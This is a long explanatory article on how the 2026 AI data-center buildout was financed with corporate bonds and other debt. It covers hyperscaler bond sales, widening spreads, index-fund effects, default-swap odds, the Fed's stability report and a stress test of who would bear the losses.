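Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the hyperscalers buy, had not sold a bond since 2021. On June 15 it raised $25 billion through seven bonds. It had sought $20 billion, but orders reached $85 billion, according to Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala in *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*. The 30-year bonds paid 65 basis points over Treasuries, according to AskFuzz's *Nvidia launches first corporate bond offering in 5 years*, about half the spread on Amazon's longest bonds in March.

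SpaceX also raised $25 billion eight days later, shortly after the largest initial public offering in history. Rating agencies placed the company in the BBB tier. Its ten-year bonds paid 140 basis points over Treasuries, about 40 more than similarly rated debt, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026). S&P expected the company to burn cash through 2030, although it had more than $100 billion on hand.

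By the Thursday after the sale, buyers of SpaceX's bonds had lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries, or 1.2% of what they had lent, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). By mid-July the yield on a 30-year SpaceX bond had risen from about 6.7% to 7.3%. At that yield, a $1,000 bond with a 6.65% coupon is worth about $922. Nvidia's bonds also weakened slightly, so investors had recent reasons to be careful when Amazon returned to the bond market in July.

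### How index funds end up with more technology debt

Some investors bought these bonds without judging the borrowers. An index fund aims to match the return of a list of bonds, and each company's weight in the list depends on the market value of its debt. A company therefore gains weight by borrowing more, unlike in a stock index, where it gains weight when investors value it more highly.

Suppose an index contains $1,000 billion of bonds, of which technology companies owe $100 billion, and a fund with $10 billion tracks it. Technology companies then sell another $50 billion, and nobody else sells any:

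Before: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%, so the fund holds $1 billion of technology bonds
After: 150 ÷ 1,050 = 14.3%, so the fund needs $1.43 billion

The fund has to buy about $430 million of technology bonds. If it has no new money, it has to sell $430 million of other companies' bonds to pay for them, which tends to raise those companies' borrowing costs, the effect that Slok worried about. If savers add $500 million to the fund, it can spend all of it on technology bonds and sell nothing. (Real index funds hold a sample of the bonds, so their purchases are less exact.)

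A downgrade to junk can force the fund to sell, because the bonds then leave an investment-grade index. Oracle was one step above junk at S&P after July, although index providers usually consider more than one agency's rating. A fall in price does not force the fund to sell, because the bonds' weight in the index and in the fund falls together.

Estimates of technology's share of the bond market depend on what each source counts. The hyperscalers sold 11% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2026 up to July 31, up from 6% in 2025, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Their share of all outstanding bonds is lower because most of those were sold in earlier years, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects it to approach 10% by 2030. June estimates of the whole technology sector's share of the investment-grade market ranged from 10.3% (Value the Markets) to nearly 12% (nbot's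 *Global Bond Insights*, 2026). Debt tied to AI in any industry made up 14% of a JPMorgan index in October 2025, more than banks' share, according to Quartz.

At a 12% share, someone with $10,000 in a bond index fund is lending $1,200 to technology companies. Most of the borrowers are strong, so this is not alarming by itself, but the same person's stock fund probably holds a lot of Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet. Baynes warned that if AI disappoints, the shares and bonds could fall together, at least modestly weakening the protection people expect from bonds. The new bonds' long maturities also make bond index funds more sensitive to interest rates.

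The indexes also omit some of the debt. Many data-center bonds are sold privately to large institutions under an SEC exemption called Rule 144A, and the Bloomberg U.S. Corporate index excludes those that will never be publicly registered.

Index funds have to buy more as the hyperscalers borrow more, but many funds that assess the risk and choose their own bonds limit how much they can lend to one company or sector. A manager near the limit has to sell older technology bonds before buying new ones.

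### Amazon's July sale

In mid-June, spreads were still at record lows. Max Lukianchikov of Goldman Sachs (2026) explained that buyers were looking at the total yield, almost 6%, and paid little attention to the part that compensated them for credit risk. Treasury yields made up most of the total. The demand showed that investors did not expect Alphabet or Amazon to default soon, but it did not show that they had carefully priced the risk of lending to them for 40 years.

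Some investors had objected to the prices. Kevin SigRist, who manages North Carolina's $143 billion pension system, said he held less hyperscaler debt than the indexes did because the spreads were "very, very tight" (Gerut, 2026, *Google, Meta, and Oracle are on a $1 trillion borrowing spree*).

On July 7, Amazon announced a $25 billion bond sale that Bank of America called a "surprise." It offered eight bonds maturing in three to 40 years. The sale came three weeks after Nvidia's and two weeks after SpaceX's. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous year had fallen to $1.2 billion, from $25.9 billion a year earlier, although its operations brought in 30% more cash.

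Investors place orders at the first price talk, and some withdraw when the banks lower the spread. The number who leave is a better test of demand than the peak, when many investors ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* gives the final orders for both of Amazon's dollar sales:

| Sale | Size | Spread on the longest bonds | Peak orders | Final orders | Final orders per $1 of bonds |
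|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March | $37 billion | 130 basis points (50 years) | $126 billion | $119 billion | $3.20 |
| SpaceX, June | $25 billion | 175 in price talk (30 years) | almost $90 billion | $73 billion | $2.90 |
| Amazon, July | $25 billion | 125 (40 years) | $62 billion | $41 billion | $1.60 |

In March, the banks cut the spread on Amazon's longest bonds by 25 basis points and lost about 6% of the orders. In July, they cut it by 20 basis points and lost a third of the orders. Many reports understated the fall in demand because they compared July's peak orders, which were 2.5 times the bonds on offer, with March's final orders, which were 3.2 times.

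Amazon also paid a new-issue concession of 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds. Alphabet and Meta had paid 10 to 15 on sales before March. Gerut reported that hyperscaler spreads widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, and that Bank of America did not yet consider the pushback significant.

Amazon's 40-year bonds had paid 85 basis points over Treasuries in November 2025. The spread had since risen by about 40 basis points, a small extra cost for Amazon of $4 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. The effect on its existing lenders was much more serious, because an investor who had bought the November bonds would have lost about 6% of their value from that change alone.

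Analysts mostly blamed the wider spreads on the quantity of bonds. Investors told GlobalCapital that they felt less urgency to buy and could wait for cheaper bonds, since the hyperscalers were bound to return. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that JPMorgan strategists agreed and described the wider spreads as an attempt to price in faster borrowing. Price movements fit this explanation. In one week of early July, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds widened by 12 basis points and Meta's by 16, while the investment-grade average rose by only two.

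Supply is only part of the explanation. Orders for Amazon's five-year bonds were about 20% higher than for its 30-year bonds, which suggests that lenders trusted the company's finances in the near term but were less sure about AI over several decades. Long bonds also lose more when interest rates rise, so part of the preference had nothing to do with Amazon. In September, Slok pointed out that default swaps on hyperscalers had become more expensive while those on banks had not, and concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' credit. That is reasonable evidence, though hedging by investors who own too many hyperscaler bonds also raises the price of swaps.

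John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, said in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that by then some bonds from companies rated AA or A were trading like BBB or even BB debt. He doubted that higher spreads would slow the borrowing, because a company that expects to earn 30% or more on its AI investments may not care about paying another half a percentage point or even a full one. If he is right, investors who wait will get better terms, so they have reason to hold back even from borrowers they trust.

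## Lenders demand more, October to December 2026

For most of September and October, the largest AI companies stayed out of the bond market. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, found no AI-related sale of $3 billion or more in September or the first half of October, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！* (2026). He must have left out Amazon's sterling bonds, which raised $5.8 billion. Papai thought the lull had kept the market calm. The average investment-grade spread widened by only one basis point between mid-August and mid-October, even though the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates again. Early in the previous two rounds of rate rises, it had widened by 27 and 15 basis points.

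But AI companies were already paying more than other borrowers. Papai recalculated the index's average spread without nine technology companies: the five hyperscalers, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the server maker Super Micro. Leaving them out narrowed the average by 2 to 2.5 basis points, whereas a year earlier it had widened it by about half a basis point. The nine made up just over 6% of the index by value, so they must have paid roughly 37 basis points more than everyone else. By the same arithmetic, they had paid about 12 less a year before. Credit worries explain only part of the change, because these companies have sold a lot of long bonds, which usually carry wider spreads.

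### Five sales in a week

Microsoft ended the lull on October 29 with $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Less than a day earlier, Goldman had forecast that Microsoft would not need debt that quarter, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Oracle and Alphabet followed on November 2, and Meta sold bonds on each of the next two days.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Coupons | Peak orders ÷ amount sold |
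|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 29 | Microsoft | $25 billion | 4.85% to 6.35% | More than 4 |
| November 2 | Oracle | $10 billion | 7.00% to 8.65% | – |
| November 2 | Alphabet | €6 billion | 3.70% to 5.25% | About 2.8 |
| November 3 | Meta | $15 billion | From 5.85% | 3.9 |
| November 4 | Meta | €9 billion | 4.30% to 6.40% | 5.9 |

The five sales raised about $67 billion, more than 60% of what the entire technology sector raised in its record quarter a year earlier. They brought the hyperscalers' total for 2026 to $296 billion, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025. Goldman said the companies were rushing to borrow because their capital spending had overtaken their operating cash, and because some were raising money for 2027 while they could be sure of finding lenders.

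The new totals also show that the summer was busier than it had seemed. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' dollar bond sales at $132 billion by the end of July and $182 billion after Microsoft's sale. Microsoft accounts for half of the $50 billion increase. The other half must be a $25 billion sale by Alphabet, which Atkins lists without a date. That sale probably took place in August, since Papai found no large sales in September or early October.

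By late October, Amazon had sold more bonds in 2026 than any borrower except Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！* (2026). Hyperscalers and data-center developers together had sold nearly $368 billion, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025.

### What Microsoft, Meta and Oracle paid

Microsoft's 30-year bonds paid 95 basis points over Treasuries and its ten-year bonds 65. Its 40-year bonds have a coupon of 6.35%, compared with 5.55% on the 40-year bonds Amazon sold in November 2025. Even a company with a AAA rating had to pay much more to borrow than a year earlier, though about three-quarters of the increase came from higher Treasury yields, which were unrelated to AI companies' credit.

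Microsoft also got a smaller discount for its credit rating than might be expected. The banks initially proposed a spread of 135 basis points on its 40-year bonds, about the same as on similar bonds from lower-rated Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Investors ordered more than four times the amount on sale (Söderlund, *Storslam för Microsoft*, 2026). The next day, the bonds' spreads widened by two or three basis points after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel.

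Meta's borrowing costs rose mainly because investors demanded more compensation for its credit risk. Its longest dollar bond, due in 2056, paid 220 basis points over Treasuries, almost 90 more than Meta paid in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). Orders peaked at $58 billion, down from $96 billion in April, but the April sale was also larger. Meta had to pay much more to attract the same demand relative to the size of the sale, a little under $4 of orders for every $1 of bonds.

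Four days before the dollar sale, S&P had changed its outlook for Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative. Moody's was less concerned and rated the new bonds Aa3, equivalent to AA-. It expected Meta to keep more cash than debt, according to the Reuters report *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026).

Meta's first euro bonds attracted €53 billion of orders, a European corporate record. The previous record was €31 billion, for the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Alphabet had received just over €17 billion of orders for its €6 billion sale two days earlier. Meta's higher yields probably attracted many of its orders, so the larger total isn't evidence that European investors trusted Meta more. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* that Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.5 times Alphabet's on bonds of similar length.

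The gap between Meta's and Alphabet's yields ranged from 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points. On bonds due in the mid-2040s, Meta paid 263 basis points over the euro benchmark and Alphabet paid 185. Ehsan inferred from this that lenders charge most for the years in which AI's returns are hardest to predict. The weaker demand for Amazon's long bonds in July is consistent with that. The euro bonds will cost Meta about €479 million a year in interest (Rijo, 2026, *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*). The two sales added about $25 billion to the $83.7 billion Meta owed at the end of September, an increase of 30%.

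Oracle sold investment-grade bonds in November, though it had told investors in February that it would do so only once in 2026. The banks first marketed the longest bond at a spread of about 360 basis points, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！* (2026). The bonds mature between 2029 and 2046, and the highest coupon is 8.65%. Oracle also sold $10 billion of new shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the sale, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

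Oracle's older bonds must have lost a lot of value. At a yield of 8.65%, a 30-year bond it sold in September 2025 with a 5.95% coupon is worth about $716 per $1,000 of face value, down from about $904 in February. Rising Treasury yields account for only about a fifth of the increase in the bond's yield since the sale, so most of the loss reflects Oracle's credit risk.

### What 10 basis points cost

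According to Goldman's figures, AI companies paid an average new-issue concession of about 18 basis points in the first days of November, while other companies paid less than seven. The average for AI sales since the start of 2025 was about eight.

Microsoft's new bond due in 2056, for example, paid 95 basis points over Treasuries. That was 21 more than its existing bond due in 2057, which was trading at 74 over Treasuries the week of the sale. The comparison is rough because the older bond has a much lower coupon, so it sells for well below its face value, which some investors like and others avoid.

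Compared with their own recent average, AI companies were paying about 10 basis points extra. On a $25 billion sale, that comes to:

$25,000,000,000 × 0.10% = $25,000,000 a year

Over 30 years, the extra cost is $750 million, compared with the roughly $170 billion of capital expenditure Microsoft expects in its current fiscal year. The increase of almost 90 basis points on Meta's longest bonds is more serious, because it would add about $225 million a year in interest on $25 billion of borrowing.

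By early November 2026, dollar investment-grade bonds had returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries that year, according to Goldman. Spreads had widened enough to cancel nearly all of the extra interest investors earned for taking more risk. Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman, expected spreads to widen further before early December.

### CoreWeave's bonds and the odds of default

Lenders demand a much higher yield from CoreWeave than from Microsoft. In October, one of CoreWeave's five-year bonds yielded 15%, up from 10% in July, according to an Economist article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The bond had lost 16% of its value. Later that month, Microsoft borrowed for five years at 5.20%. On $1 billion of debt, that difference is $98 million a year.

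The 15% yield is roughly what CoreWeave would have to pay to borrow more, and the company needs to keep borrowing to finish its data centers. Other developers also offered high yields, some of up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and 10% on junk bonds.

The price of CoreWeave's credit default swaps implied a chance of more than 60% that it would default within five years. The rule of thumb behind such odds, the same one that gave Oracle's in 2025, depends on the recovery rate, the share of their money that lenders would get back after a default:

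Annual chance of default ≈ premium ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

Oracle's premium at the end of October was about 275 basis points, or 2.75% a year. At the conventional recovery rate of 40%, a default would cost the seller 60% of the amount insured. Dividing 2.75% by 0.6 gives a 4.6% chance of default each year. The chance of avoiding default is then 95.4% each year and 79% over five years, so the chance of default within five years is about 21%.

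The number of defaults implied by the premiums depends heavily on the recovery rate. In the telecom bust, bond investors recovered just over 20% of their money. If investors expected to recover that little from AI companies, the same premiums would imply fewer defaults, because each default would cost the seller more.

| Company | Annual premium, October 2026 | Five-year chance of default at 40% recovery | At 20% recovery |
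|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.54% | 4% | 3% |
| Meta | 1.16% | 9% | 7% |
| Broadcom | 1.36% | 11% | 8% |
| Oracle | 2.75% | 21% | 16% |
| CoreWeave | About 10% (estimated) | 60% | 49% |

The quoted article gives no premium or recovery rate for CoreWeave, so the 10% premium is an estimate based on a 60% chance of default and an assumed 40% recovery rate. It looks about right, because CoreWeave's bond yielded roughly 10 percentage points more than a five-year Treasury. The same method gives a chance of default of a little over 40% for November 2025, when the premium was around 6.4%.

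These numbers are probably too high as forecasts, for the same reasons as Oracle's in 2025, but the ranking is more reliable. Investors considered a Microsoft default very unlikely, had real doubts about Oracle and thought CoreWeave might well fail.

### The cash shortfall

The third-quarter results showed why even the strongest companies were borrowing. Alphabet spent $51.36 billion on capital expenditure, and its free cash flow was minus $9.01 billion, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). Adding the two gives its operating cash:

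51.36 − 9.01 = $42.35 billion

Alphabet spent $1.21 on buildings and equipment for every dollar its operations brought in. A year earlier, five of the largest technology companies had together spent about 53 cents per dollar. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, falling to minus $2.12 billion after a small surplus in the second quarter. Goldman found that the five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was negative.

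Amazon spent the most, at $77 billion in three months. It also arranged a credit line of up to about $80 billion to pay for equipment between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. If Amazon keeps spending at the same rate, the credit line would cover only about three months of that period.

Moody's Ratings, the rating agency rather than Zandi's firm, measured the gap over a longer period. It expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *มูดี้ส์คาดยอดใช้จ่าย AI พุ่งแตะ 1 ล้านล้านดอลล์*. They generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June. The difference is $156 billion, which probably overstates the 2026 gap because the companies' cash flow has been growing.

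The hyperscalers sold almost twice that much in bonds. Some of the money replaced old debt and some may have gone into savings, but such a large difference also supports Goldman's view that they were borrowing early for 2027.

A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. Alphabet could have avoided a shortfall by building fewer data centers, and its existing businesses would have carried on. In 2025, most of the hyperscalers could have paid for their data centers by returning less cash to shareholders, but by the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta could not have done so even without dividends or buybacks.

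### Brill's case that earnings have kept up

Matt Brill, who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks the hyperscalers' debt is less worrying than it looks. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, written for Fortune on November 30, Brill (2026) wrote that they owed $365 billion more than at the end of 2024, but that their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) had grown by $323 billion. They can hope to earn that extra amount every year, so the additional debt equals only about 14 months of additional earnings, a much better ratio than the telecoms had in the 1990s.

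Brill's figures appear to be slightly out of date. A month after Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, he wrote that it was the only major hyperscaler that hadn't sold any in 2026. His totals for Meta and Oracle also omit their November bonds. The omitted sales total about $60 billion. If his figure for total debt leaves them out too, the increase is closer to $425 billion, or 16 months of additional earnings, which is still fairly low.

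A larger problem is what EBITDA leaves out. Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, and chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 5.5% to buy chips that last five years, and the chips bring in $25 billion a year after running costs:

| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| EBITDA | 25 |
| Depreciation (100 ÷ 5) | −20 |
| Interest | −5.5 |
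| Profit before tax | −0.5 |

The company's debt is four times its EBITDA, a level many lenders would accept. But the company loses $500 million a year, and after five years it has to buy new chips or stop earning revenue.

The same adjustment greatly changes Brill's totals. The largest technology companies planned capital expenditure of about $380 billion in 2025, and Moody's Ratings expected $800 billion in 2026. If half of the two years' total goes to equipment that lasts five years, its depreciation will be about $118 billion a year, more than a third of the $323 billion increase in EBITDA. Some of that isn't an added cost, because the companies were already replacing older equipment in 2024. Earnings could also rise further, because some of the new chips aren't running yet. Even so, Brill's comparison makes the debt look considerably easier to carry than it is.

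EBITDA also doesn't show which businesses earned the money. Much of the growth could have come from Meta's advertising or Amazon's shops. Lenders can rely on that income too, so the growth supports Brill's argument that the companies can repay, but it is weak evidence that the data centers will earn back their cost.

Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. He cites projections that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling over that period. If AI sales are weaker than expected, the companies will have to borrow for longer or build less.

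Fortune disclosed that Invesco may hold bonds from the companies Brill discusses, so he has a reason to be reassuring. He also has a reason to want lower prices, because he is keeping cash to buy more as the market "continues to cheapen." He seems confident that the hyperscalers will repay their debt but expects them to offer better terms if he waits.

### Forecasts for 2027 and the market in December

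Moody's Ratings expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 and to rely more on debt. It thinks most of the hyperscalers can manage this, but if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, it expects higher financing costs to slow spending, particularly at companies with less room to borrow. John Queen of Capital Group took the less cautious view that higher spreads would not slow the borrowing. Both could be right, because Queen was thinking of companies that expect very high returns and can still borrow easily.

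S&P's forecast is much higher, with the six largest hyperscalers investing over $1.4 trillion in 2027 and over $8 trillion in the six years ending in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). The $400 billion gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two agencies disagree about the pace of building, because they may have chosen different companies or counted different kinds of investment.

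S&P expects global bond issuance to grow by only 2.7% in 2027. Governments, banks and companies had sold $6.61 trillion of bonds by late October 2026, and 2.7% of that is about $180 billion. Goldman expects the five hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, $144 billion more than they had sold by early November. If both forecasts are roughly right, most of the growth will come from those five companies. Goldman also expects about $300 billion more in bonds and loans for individual AI projects, which would leave little or no growth for anyone else.

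Many of the candidates who won in November's midterm elections had promised to restrict data-center construction. On November 5, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 by 6.4%, according to 凤凰网. Goldman's economists expected any local construction bans to be short-lived, although the bans could affect about 45% of the data-center capacity planned in the United States.

Zandi had said that a fall in share prices could quickly turn the companies' debt into a problem, but the strongest borrowers could still sell bonds after prices fell. On November 12, Alphabet offered its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars and received early orders worth about $5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Some of those orders came from the banks arranging the sales, so outside demand was lower.

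The average investment-grade spread was about 89 basis points on November 4, just before the fall in share prices. Lynam expected it to rise a little above its March peak of 93. At the end of November, Brill put it in the high 70s, but that figure may date from the same time as his list of bond sales. On December 4, S&P still considered spreads unusually narrow. It expected borrowers to find enough money in 2027, but expected weaker companies to pay more and to lose access to the market sooner if conditions worsened.

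It is not yet clear whether technology companies will sell more bonds in the fourth quarter of 2026 than the $108.7 billion they sold a year earlier. Hyperscalers have sold $67 billion, so the sector needs about $42 billion more by the end of December to match that total. This could come from Alphabet's Asian bonds, other technology companies and any further hyperscaler sales.

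## Who would bear the losses: estimates published from August to December 2026

Zandi warned that technology companies' debt threatened the financial system, but he did not estimate how much lenders could lose or say which ones would bear the losses. On November 13, 2026, the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly Financial Stability Report included its first section on borrowing for data centers. The finance scholar Stefan Hepp went further and ran a stress test, which estimates losses in a hypothetical crisis.

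### What the Federal Reserve counted

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, that borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing" in 2026 up to October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Hyperscalers' bonds make up only about a third of this debt, roughly $229 billion. The rest comes from chipmakers, data-center developers and other borrowers, and the financing includes private loans, structured credit and project finance, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site Yicai. The Fed used data up to October 28, so it missed Microsoft's $25 billion sale a day later and the other four hyperscaler sales about a week later.

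The Fed's other figures measure quite different things:

| Measure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| New debt in 2026, up to October | More than $680 billion | Borrowing for advanced computing by companies of all kinds |
| Debt outstanding in October | More than $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing that borrowers still owe |
| Debt of seven large companies | More than $800 billion | Everything they report as debt, whatever they spent it on |
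| Leases that have not begun | More than $1 trillion | Future rent owed by the same seven companies |
| Contracts and guarantees | More than $2 trillion | Other promises by the same seven companies |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Exposure to technology companies, developers, SPVs, private credit funds and utilities |

The seven companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts their debt above $800 billion by the second quarter, but Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected it to reach that level by the end of the year. His timing is probably right, because he was citing the Fed's own report in a speech.

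The $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees attracted the most attention, partly because it does not appear on balance sheets as debt. As the Fed cautioned, it is not comparable with debt. The Fed counts a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year as $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $9.7 billion today. Debt on a balance sheet excludes future interest, so comparing it with the full $15 billion overstates the lease.

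Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the buyer pays for a fixed quantity of electricity, for example, even if it doesn't use it. The buyer gets the electricity in return, and may well need it. A company that gives a residual value guarantee pays only if the asset sells for less than the guaranteed price. If it guarantees that a set of chips will be worth $10 billion and they sell for $7 billion, it pays $3 billion. Barr described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value", and the guarantees would reach their maximum only if every guaranteed asset were worthless.

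Adding the Fed's numbers together would count the same data center several times. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion from a bank in 2026, and Microsoft agrees to rent the finished building for $1.2 billion a year over 15 years. The loan adds $10 billion each to the new debt and the banks' exposure, and the lease adds $18 billion to Microsoft's commitments, for a total of $38 billion.

The banks' figure of nearly $1 trillion also combines lending to very safe borrowers with riskier lending, such as a credit line to Microsoft and a loan to an unfinished data center. According to EconoTimes, the Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient and reviews these exposures in its annual stress test of the largest banks. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold most of the riskier debt. The private lenders include business development companies, which are funds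 that lend to smaller businesses and are open to ordinary investors.

### What the 87% measures

News reports also gave a lot of space to the Fed's survey of market professionals, in which 87% named AI as a leading risk to the financial system. That percentage is imprecise because the sample was small. In September and October 2026, New York Fed staff spoke to 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, and 20 of them named AI. The next most common answer, a broad fall in the price of risky assets, came from 12 people. In the spring survey, 10 of 20 people had named AI.

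*Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May report, describes the survey as part of the Fed's "market intelligence gathering." The survey shows how many people have a risk in mind. Someone who sees a 5% chance of an AI crisis counts the same as someone who sees a 50% chance, and neither has to estimate the damage it would do.

As in the spring, the answer "AI" covered risks other than debt, such as cyberattacks and a fall in share prices, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The contacts named AI most often, but they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most severe damage, according to 樊. The survey is good evidence that AI had become the main topic of concern on Wall Street by the fall, but weak evidence about the size of any losses on debt.

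### Hepp's stress test

Hepp started by mapping who had lent how much for AI infrastructure. His Chicago Booth article gives these amounts:

| Type of lending | Amount | What repayment mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion | The whole company |
| Project and data-center loans | $250 billion | Rent from the tenants of a particular site |
| Private credit | $200 billion | The individual borrower |
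| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Income from the assets behind them |
| Loans to specialist computing companies | $35 billion | The borrower's customers and the resale value of its chips |

The total is about $1.07 trillion. Almost half of it is the hyperscalers' bonds, which are the safest part. Hepp did not include financing from suppliers, such as a chipmaker's guarantee of a customer's loan, because he found no reliable way to measure it. He also excluded leases that the hyperscalers had signed but not yet begun, which S&P Global Ratings put at about $675 billion.

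He then assumed that investors lose faith in AI and that shares of AI-related companies lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. He chose the range to illustrate a severe shock, not to forecast one. The loss would equal 12% to 17% of the value of all US shares at the end of 2025, which the Fed put at $83 trillion. The comparison is rough because share prices have changed since then and some AI companies are foreign.

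Most borrowers can keep paying after a stock market crash. A data center with a solvent tenant, for example, collects the same rent as before. How quickly a loan gets into trouble depends on its terms, and loans secured by shares get into trouble fastest. Suppose a fund has borrowed $40 million against shares worth $100 million, and the lender allows it to borrow at most 50% of their value. If the shares fall by 30%, the loan is 57% of their value. To get back to 50%, the fund has to sell $10 million of shares and repay that much of the loan, leaving it with $30 million of debt against $60 million of shares.

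Lenders who accept chips as security can do something similar. If they lend up to 70% of the chips' value, a company can borrow $70 million against chips worth $100 million. If the lender later values the chips at $60 million, the limit falls to $42 million, and a company that borrowed the full $70 million has to find $28 million. Problems with project loans usually develop more slowly. They arise when the tenant's finances weaken, the borrower breaks a covenant, or the loan matures and no lender will refinance it.

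Hepp calculated that lenders would lose between $60 billion and $140 billion, roughly 1% of what shareholders would lose in the same scenario. He expects strong investment-grade companies to suffer wider spreads rather than defaults, so nearly all of the credit losses must come from the other $545 billion of lending. Lenders would lose 11% to 26% of that amount. The upper estimate already implies widespread defaults among the weaker borrowers. At the conventional recovery rate of 40%, borrowers would have to default on $100 billion to $233 billion, which at the upper end is more than two-fifths of the $545 billion. At the 20% recovery rate of the telecom bust, defaults of $75 billion to $175 billion would produce the same losses.

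### Who loses first

A project's owners bear losses first, then its junior lenders, then its senior lenders. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which the owners put in $2 billion, junior lenders $2 billion and senior lenders $6 billion. Its tenant fails, and the building sells for $7 billion. The senior lenders get all their money back. The junior lenders get the remaining $1 billion, half of what they lent, and the owners get nothing.

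Banks mostly make the senior loans, according to Hepp. Private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds hold more of the junior debt, and they would pass their losses on to their own investors, mainly pension plans and endowments. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money, as would shareholders in business development companies. Traditional insurers mostly hold senior debt, so they would lose less in the end, though the market value of their investments could fall a long way first. The Fed named much the same groups as owners of the riskier debt, which supports Hepp's account.

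If demand for AI computing is lower than expected, a pension plan that owns Microsoft shares, a data-center fund, a stake in a private credit fund and securities from an insurer could see all four lose value at the same time. The plan might treat them as four different kinds of investment and think it has spread its risks.

Hepp does not expect a repeat of 2008, partly because many of these lenders do not depend on short-term funding. Their loans rarely trade, so losses would probably emerge over months or years as borrowers failed to refinance, fund managers lowered their valuations and developers delayed projects. That makes a sudden panic less likely than in the senators' scenario, in which short-term lenders demand their money back from the funds. It also means savers could be the last to learn how much they have lost.

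Some of Hepp's inputs are uncertain, particularly the $200 billion of private credit, which he estimated himself. BIS economists arrived at a similar number. If the true figure were twice as high and lenders lost the same share of it, the upper estimate of losses would rise from $140 billion to about $190 billion. A higher figure for hyperscaler bonds would raise the estimate much less, because Hepp expects few losses on them.

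Hepp's working paper *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) argues that much of the lending rests on long-term contracts and expected income rather than on cash that borrowers have already earned. Such contracts raise a company's value, the higher value lets it borrow more, and the company spends the money on more infrastructure. The same process can work in reverse. Suppose a developer has a contract worth $1 billion a year and borrows six times that amount, or $6 billion. If lenders begin to doubt that the customer will stay and will lend only four times the contract's annual value, the developer has to find $2 billion when its debt matures, even though the customer has paid every bill. Losses could then spread to projects that would have been sound if their lenders had stayed calm.

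### Anthropic's $35 billion of chips

One deal in Hepp's Chicago Booth article illustrates the supplier guarantees that he could not measure. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV to raise $35 billion of debt for computing capacity for Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Apollo's financing arm owns the SPV.

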